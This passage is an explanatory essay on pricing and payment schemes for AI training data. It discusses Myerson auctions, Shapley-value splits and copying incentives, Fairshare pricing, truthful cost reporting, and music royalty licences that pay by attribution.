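Degrading the data gives buyers a reason to bid more. To make honest bids the best choice, the marketplace uses a payment rule that the economist Roger Myerson published in 1981:

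$$b\,G(b) - \int_0^b G(z)\,dz$$

Here b is the bid and G(z) is the improvement the buyer would get by bidding z. The first term is what the improvement is worth to the buyer if the bid is honest, and the second is a discount.

Suppose the price is $8,000 a point, the full data adds 12 points, and lower bids reduce the gain in proportion, so that a bid of $4,000 gets 6 points. A buyer that really values a point at $4,000 has these choices:

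| Bid per point | Improvement | Value to the buyer | Payment | Left for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 3 points | $12,000 | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| $4,000 | 6 points | $24,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $6,000 | 9 points | $36,000 | $27,000 | $9,000 |
| $8,000 | 12 points | $48,000 | $48,000 | $0 |

The company that values a point at $10,000 does best by bidding that amount. Any bid of $8,000 or more would get it all 12 points for $48,000, so bidding slightly less than $10,000 wouldn't save money. Bidding only $4,000 would save it $36,000 but lose it 6 points worth $60,000.

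The system is wasteful, though, because the marketplace could give the poorer buyer all 12 points at no extra cost to anyone. It withholds half of them only to keep richer buyers from bidding low.

The marketplace keeps a list of candidate prices, each with a weight that starts at 1. After every sale, it calculates what each price would have earned from that buyer and raises that price's weight accordingly. It then draws the next price at random, favouring those with higher weights. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the average revenue approaches what the best fixed price would have earned. Their upper bound on the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log N / N), where N is the number of buyers, so it is about seven times smaller after 10,000 buyers than after 100.

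The best fixed price is a modest target because it is a single price for all the data. If one group of buyers needs only dataset X and another needs only Y, pricing each dataset separately would usually earn more. Agarwal and colleagues use a single price because finding good separate prices for many overlapping datasets would take too much computation.

The design would be hard to use for language models. The payment depends on the improvement at every lower bid, so the marketplace has to train models for each buyer on data degraded to many different levels. This takes little compute for a small demand forecast but a great deal for a large model. The proof that buyers will bid honestly also assumes that cleaner data never makes the predictions worse. Agarwal and colleagues say this is true of essentially all machine-learning algorithms, but negative transfer is common, and adding noise to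 a harmful dataset could easily improve the model.

The rule also requires that each buyer's value be expressed as a single number. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey of data markets that designing such auctions becomes far harder when even two numbers are needed.

### Copied data

Splitting the buyer's payment by Shapley value gives sellers a reason to list copies of their data. Suppose the owner of A made the copy B. If the owner lists only A, the Shapley values are 8.5 points for A and 3.5 for C. If the owner lists both A and B, each is worth 4.5, so the owner gets 9 points and C gets 3. At $10,000 a point, the copy earns the owner an extra $5,000 at C's expense, although the model is no better.

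Further copies would push C's value towards 2 points, its leave-one-out value, but never below it. A seller whose data is fully replaceable has no such minimum. If A and B have different owners and A's owner lists one more copy of A, that owner's credit rises from 4.5 to about 6.2 points, while B's falls from 4.5 to 3.1. With enough copies, A's owner could take nearly all of B's share.

Agarwal and colleagues correct for this by reducing each dataset's Shapley value φ according to its similarity s to every other dataset:

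$$\psi_i = \phi_i \, e^{-\lambda \sum_{j \ne i} s_{ij}}$$

The similarity is 1 for identical data and 0 for unrelated data. They set λ to the natural logarithm of 2, so every exact copy on the market halves a dataset's payment. Suppose C has a similarity of 0.5 to both A and B, and the company pays the full $120,000:

| Datasets listed | Rule | Owner of A and B | Owner of C | Not paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
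| A and C | Shapley | $85,000 | $35,000 | $0 |
| A, B and C | Shapley | $90,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| A and C | Corrected | $60,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 |
| A, B and C | Corrected | $32,000 | $15,000 | $73,000 |

Under the corrected rule, copying costs the owner of A $28,000. But the values no longer add up to the whole payment. Someone else has to keep the rest, presumably the marketplace, which would then profit whenever its sellers' data overlapped. The owner of C also loses $10,000 because of a copy it had nothing to do with. The rule also penalizes two sellers who independently collected the same data as much as it would if one had copied the other.

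Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the marketplace doesn't know who its sellers are, no rule can both pay out all the money and make copying unprofitable while keeping the other Shapley axioms. A marketplace that knew who owned each dataset could count all of an owner's data as one player, so A's owner would get 8.5 points with or without the copy. A dishonest owner could get around this by registering a second company.

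The guarantee also covers only exact copies. The similarity measures that Agarwal and colleagues suggest include cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. Suppose a shop counts 90 passers-by in one minute and 110 in the next, and also offers a second version with 100 subtracted from each count, giving −10 and 10. Most forecasting models would learn the same thing from either version, but the cosine similarity between the versions is only about 0.1, so the shop would avoid most of the penalty.

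### Fairshare and sellers who can leave

Sellers in this marketplace decide only what to list. In *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), sellers set their own prices and can leave if buyers pay too little. The paper is mainly concerned with annotators, the often badly paid workers who write and label training examples.

In their model, the sellers set prices first, and each buyer then picks the combination of datasets that gives it the most value for its money within its budget. Everyone can see what each dataset is worth to each buyer. A seller's best price, called the fairshare price, is always the most that one of the buyers would pay, like the $72,000 in the example with three companies. At any price between two buyers' limits, the seller could charge more without losing a sale. The most a buyer would pay is the lesser of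 what the dataset adds for it and what remains of its budget.

The argument against underpaying sellers is that they eventually leave. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with one buyer and one seller. The data is worth 2 to the buyer in every period, but the buyer's budget is only 1, so the fairshare price is 1. The buyer values each period 5 percent less than the one before. In their other simulations, the chance that a seller stays equals the fraction of the fairshare price that it receives. If the same applies here, a buyer that always pays the full price makes 1 per period, for a discounted total of 20. A buyer that pays half makes 1.5 in the first period but has only a 50 percent chance of keeping the seller for the next, so its expected total is about 2.9. Paying half is ahead only for the first two periods.

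This result depends on the small budget. With a budget of 2, the fairshare price would also be 2, so the buyer would gain nothing by paying it and would do better with almost any lower price. The proof excludes this case by requiring the buyer to care enough about the future. When the price equals the data's full value, no buyer that discounts the future at all can meet that requirement. In the A, B, C example, a single firm selling all three datasets would charge the company $60,000 if the company's budget was $60,000, and the full $120,000 if its budget was $200,000. The price would depend partly on the company's budget, so the company would have good reason to hide it.

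Zhang and colleagues also simulated a market with two buyers, one rich and one poor, and ten sellers over 100 periods. In each period, every seller offered a new dataset of 300 examples. The main results use medical exam questions and Pythia-1b, a language model with a billion parameters. The researchers compared the fairshare price with half that price, a random price below it, and a fixed price equal to 10 percent of the data's average value.

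With fairshare prices, sellers earned the most over time and the rich buyer also did best in the long run. The poor buyer did worse at first, because it couldn't afford much of the extra data that sellers stayed to offer. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes the scheme as particularly beneficial for buyers with limited budgets.

Low prices fail in the simulation because it assumes that underpaid sellers leave. At half the fairshare price, a seller has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of staying for ten periods, so the low-price markets soon run out of data. Real annotators probably would not leave so quickly, since the paper describes a market that has persistently underpaid them.

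In another experiment, buyers that valued examples with a gradient-based influence score got strong models for less money than buyers that valued every example equally, at random or by matching words. But the scores' rank correlation with the measured effect of one training step on each example was only 0.54 for mathematics and 0.42 for physical reasoning. At that level, the scores would identify the more valuable of two examples about two thirds of the time. They could help a buyer choose a few thousand examples, but prices based on them would be wrong for many individual examples.

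### Getting sellers to report their costs honestly

Fairshare also assumes that everyone knows the values that prices depend on. In *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025) consider sellers who alone know their costs, such as the expense of collecting the data or the loss of privacy from sharing it. Sellers report their costs to the marketplace, which then chooses how much data to take from each one to maximize the buyers' gains minus the reported costs.

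If it then pays by leave-one-out or Shapley value, sellers profit from exaggerating their costs. A seller that does this supplies less data, and the others may supply more to fill the gap. Its leave-one-out payment depends on the buyer's total performance, so it includes some of the benefit of the others' extra data. In a simulated market with three sellers, a seller with a true cost of 5 earned the most under Shapley payments by reporting 8. For leave-one-out payments, the paper gives the most profitable reported cost as 9 in one sentence and 6 in the next.

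Fan and colleagues instead adapt Myerson's rule to pay sellers. When the buyer takes either a whole dataset or none of it, the rule pays each chosen seller the highest cost it could have reported and still been chosen. Suppose A's owner reports a cost of $20,000, B's owner $30,000 and C's owner $10,000:

| Datasets bought | Value to the company | Reported costs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | $120,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
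| B and C | $120,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| A | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| A, B and C | $120,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

The company buys A and C. A's owner could have reported up to $30,000 before B became the better choice, so it receives $30,000. C's owner could have reported up to $20,000 before the company would have preferred to buy A alone, so it receives $20,000. Neither owner can raise its payment by lying, because its report affects only whether the company buys from it. The company pays $50,000 for an improvement worth $120,000.

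These payments reflect competition in a way that Shapley values do not, because B's cost limits what A's owner can earn even though nobody buys B. But the rule does not protect against copying. If B's owner had copied A for free and reported a cost of zero, the company would pay $20,000 for B, and A's owner would receive nothing.

Fan and colleagues prove that Myerson's rule pays less than any other rule that keeps sellers honest and covers their costs. When the marketplace can take any amount of data from each seller, Myerson's rule gives the same payments as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, another standard auction rule. That mechanism is easier to calculate, but it still requires retraining the model without each seller's data in turn.

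The payments can exceed what the data is worth if datasets are useful only together. Suppose a defunct company's support tickets and code history are worthless separately but worth $120,000 as a pair, and each costs its owner $10,000. Each owner could report a cost of up to $110,000 and still make the sale, so the rule would pay them $220,000 in total. Fan and colleagues have no solution for such data, but they can divide the payments so that no buyer pays more than it gains if each additional dataset adds less than the one before.

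Fan and colleagues prove that when buyers also keep their values private, no payment rule can at once keep both sides honest, leave nobody worse off, avoid an outside subsidy and always produce the best trades. Their scheme assumes that the buyers' gains are known, while Agarwal and colleagues assume that sellers already have the data and lose nothing by sharing it. In real markets, buyers and sellers often both keep their values private, so any practical scheme will have to give up at least one of these properties.

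### Guaranteeing sellers a minimum

A marketplace can also influence which sellers get paid by choosing whose data to use. Suppose it serves many companies like the one in the example and collects $120,000 from each. If it always supplies A and C, A's owner receives $85,000 per sale under Shapley values and B's owner receives nothing. If it always supplies B and C, B's owner receives the $85,000 and A's owner receives nothing. If it alternates between the two pairs, the owners of A and B each average $42,500 per sale. The marketplace collects the same amount in every case, so maximising revenue alone does not determine who gets paid.

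*Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets* (Joseph, Song and Chaudhury, 2026) proposes guaranteeing every seller a minimum payment and then earning as much as possible. Joseph and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. It remains NP-hard even if all buyers are of one type and all sellers have the same minimum. The difficulty comes from the number of combinations the marketplace could offer.

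They also describe a fast approximate method for data with diminishing returns, but its guarantee is weak. Both the total revenue and each seller's minimum may shrink by a factor that grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of sellers. For 1,000 sellers that factor is about 7, ignoring constants and some smaller terms, so a seller with a promised minimum of $7,000 might be guaranteed only $1,000. The method may do much better than this worst case on real data, but Joseph and colleagues report no experiments. They also leave open how to stop sellers from exaggerating the minimum they need.

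### A price per token

All these schemes require a lot of computation for each buyer. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, propose something closer to a price list:

$$\text{price} = p_{\text{base}} \times \text{tokens} \times (1 + \beta V)$$

The base price is an amount per token, V is a score between 0 and 1, and β sets the largest premium. If β is 1, the highest-scoring data costs twice as much per token as the lowest-scoring data. The score combines measures of text quality, a leave-one-out test on a small proxy model, influence functions and Shapley values.

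The formula never gives a price of zero, even for data that makes the model worse. A seller can also raise the price by padding the dataset. With β at 1, adding a second copy of every document would double the token count and raise the price unless the score fell from 1 to 0.

The evidence for the score is very thin. Xu and colleagues used 12 training examples from each of three fields, with a simple word-based classifier as the proxy. They report a correlation of 0.986 between the proxy's estimates and the "realized utility" of the data, but the same proxy defines that utility, so, as they acknowledge, the test shows only that the procedure is consistent with itself. The combined score, which sets the price, reached a correlation of only 0.483. Nobody has tested whether it predicts what the data would do for a language model.

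### Substitutable data and data unions

None of these formulas would prevent A and B from undercutting each other in an open market. Jia and colleagues suggest that matching data to tasks might help, because a dataset that looks redundant on its own could be valuable when combined with others, for example by adding cases from an underrepresented group. They also propose that members of a data union could agree on minimum standards for what they offer.

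In the example, if the company already has C, either A or B would add 7 points, worth $70,000. If the owners of A and B competed, they might get almost nothing. If they formed a union and refused to sell separately, they could ask for up to $70,000 and split it. If C's owner joined as well, the union could ask for up to $120,000.

A union like this would be fragile, because an outsider with a third copy could offer it for a few dollars and each member would be tempted to make a private deal. An agreement between competitors to keep prices up could also break competition law. Unions therefore seem most promising where outsiders can't easily supply a substitute and the law already allows collective licensing.

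### Music licences that pay by influence

Songwriters already license their work collectively, and some of their organisations are trying to base payments on how much each song influences an AI model's output. The most developed public example is Swedish. STIM, which collects royalties for about 100,000 music creators, signed a licence in September 2025 with Songfox, a Stockholm startup whose customers make AI-generated songs (Desmarais, 2025, Euronews). According to CDO Magazine, AI companies pay a mix of licence fees and revenue shares.

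STIM splits payments for training equally among all the works in the licence, regardless of how much each one contributed to the model. It divides payments for generated music by attribution, which means estimating which works influenced each new song. The AI company has to use an attribution provider, such as the startup Sureel. Where attribution isn't reliable enough, STIM bases the split on how the service used the works in its training data.

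Attribution differs from the valuation a buyer of training data would want because it divides the income from songs a model has already produced, so it needs no test score or forecast. But payments per song still require accurate scores for individual works, and influence scores for single pieces of text have been very unstable from one training run to the next.

CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* says that attribution makes revenues "auditable in real time", but STIM itself describes the technology as relatively new and untested. STIM started with two startups, and Music Business Worldwide reports that the launch was deliberately limited. There seem to be no public figures for how much money has been distributed through attribution, how often STIM uses the fallback, or how well the attributions agree with the results of retraining.

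Who owns the attribution provider also matters, because a valuer can favour some contributors through its choice of method. AInauten's *How Musicians Can Get Paid for Training AI* reports that Warner Music Group has acquired Sureel. If so, a company that earns royalties from songs now owns a firm that helps decide how to divide those royalties.

A Canadian scheme is at an earlier stage. SOCAN, which represents more than 200,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, approved the startup Musical AI as an attribution provider in July 2026. Creators have to opt in, and Musical AI's reports on which works influenced a song can feed into royalty calculations (ArtistDirect, *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music*, 2026). The headline of Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators for AI Use* (2026) suggests that payment will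 come later.

Other music deals share money with artists, but the companies involved have not said publicly that they measure influence. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026) reports that Warner's artists and songwriters will receive part of the revenue of Suno, whose models generate songs. The distributor Symphonic has licensed independent music to the AI company Sonilo, which promises to pay artists for training, but Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) reports that questions about royalties remain.
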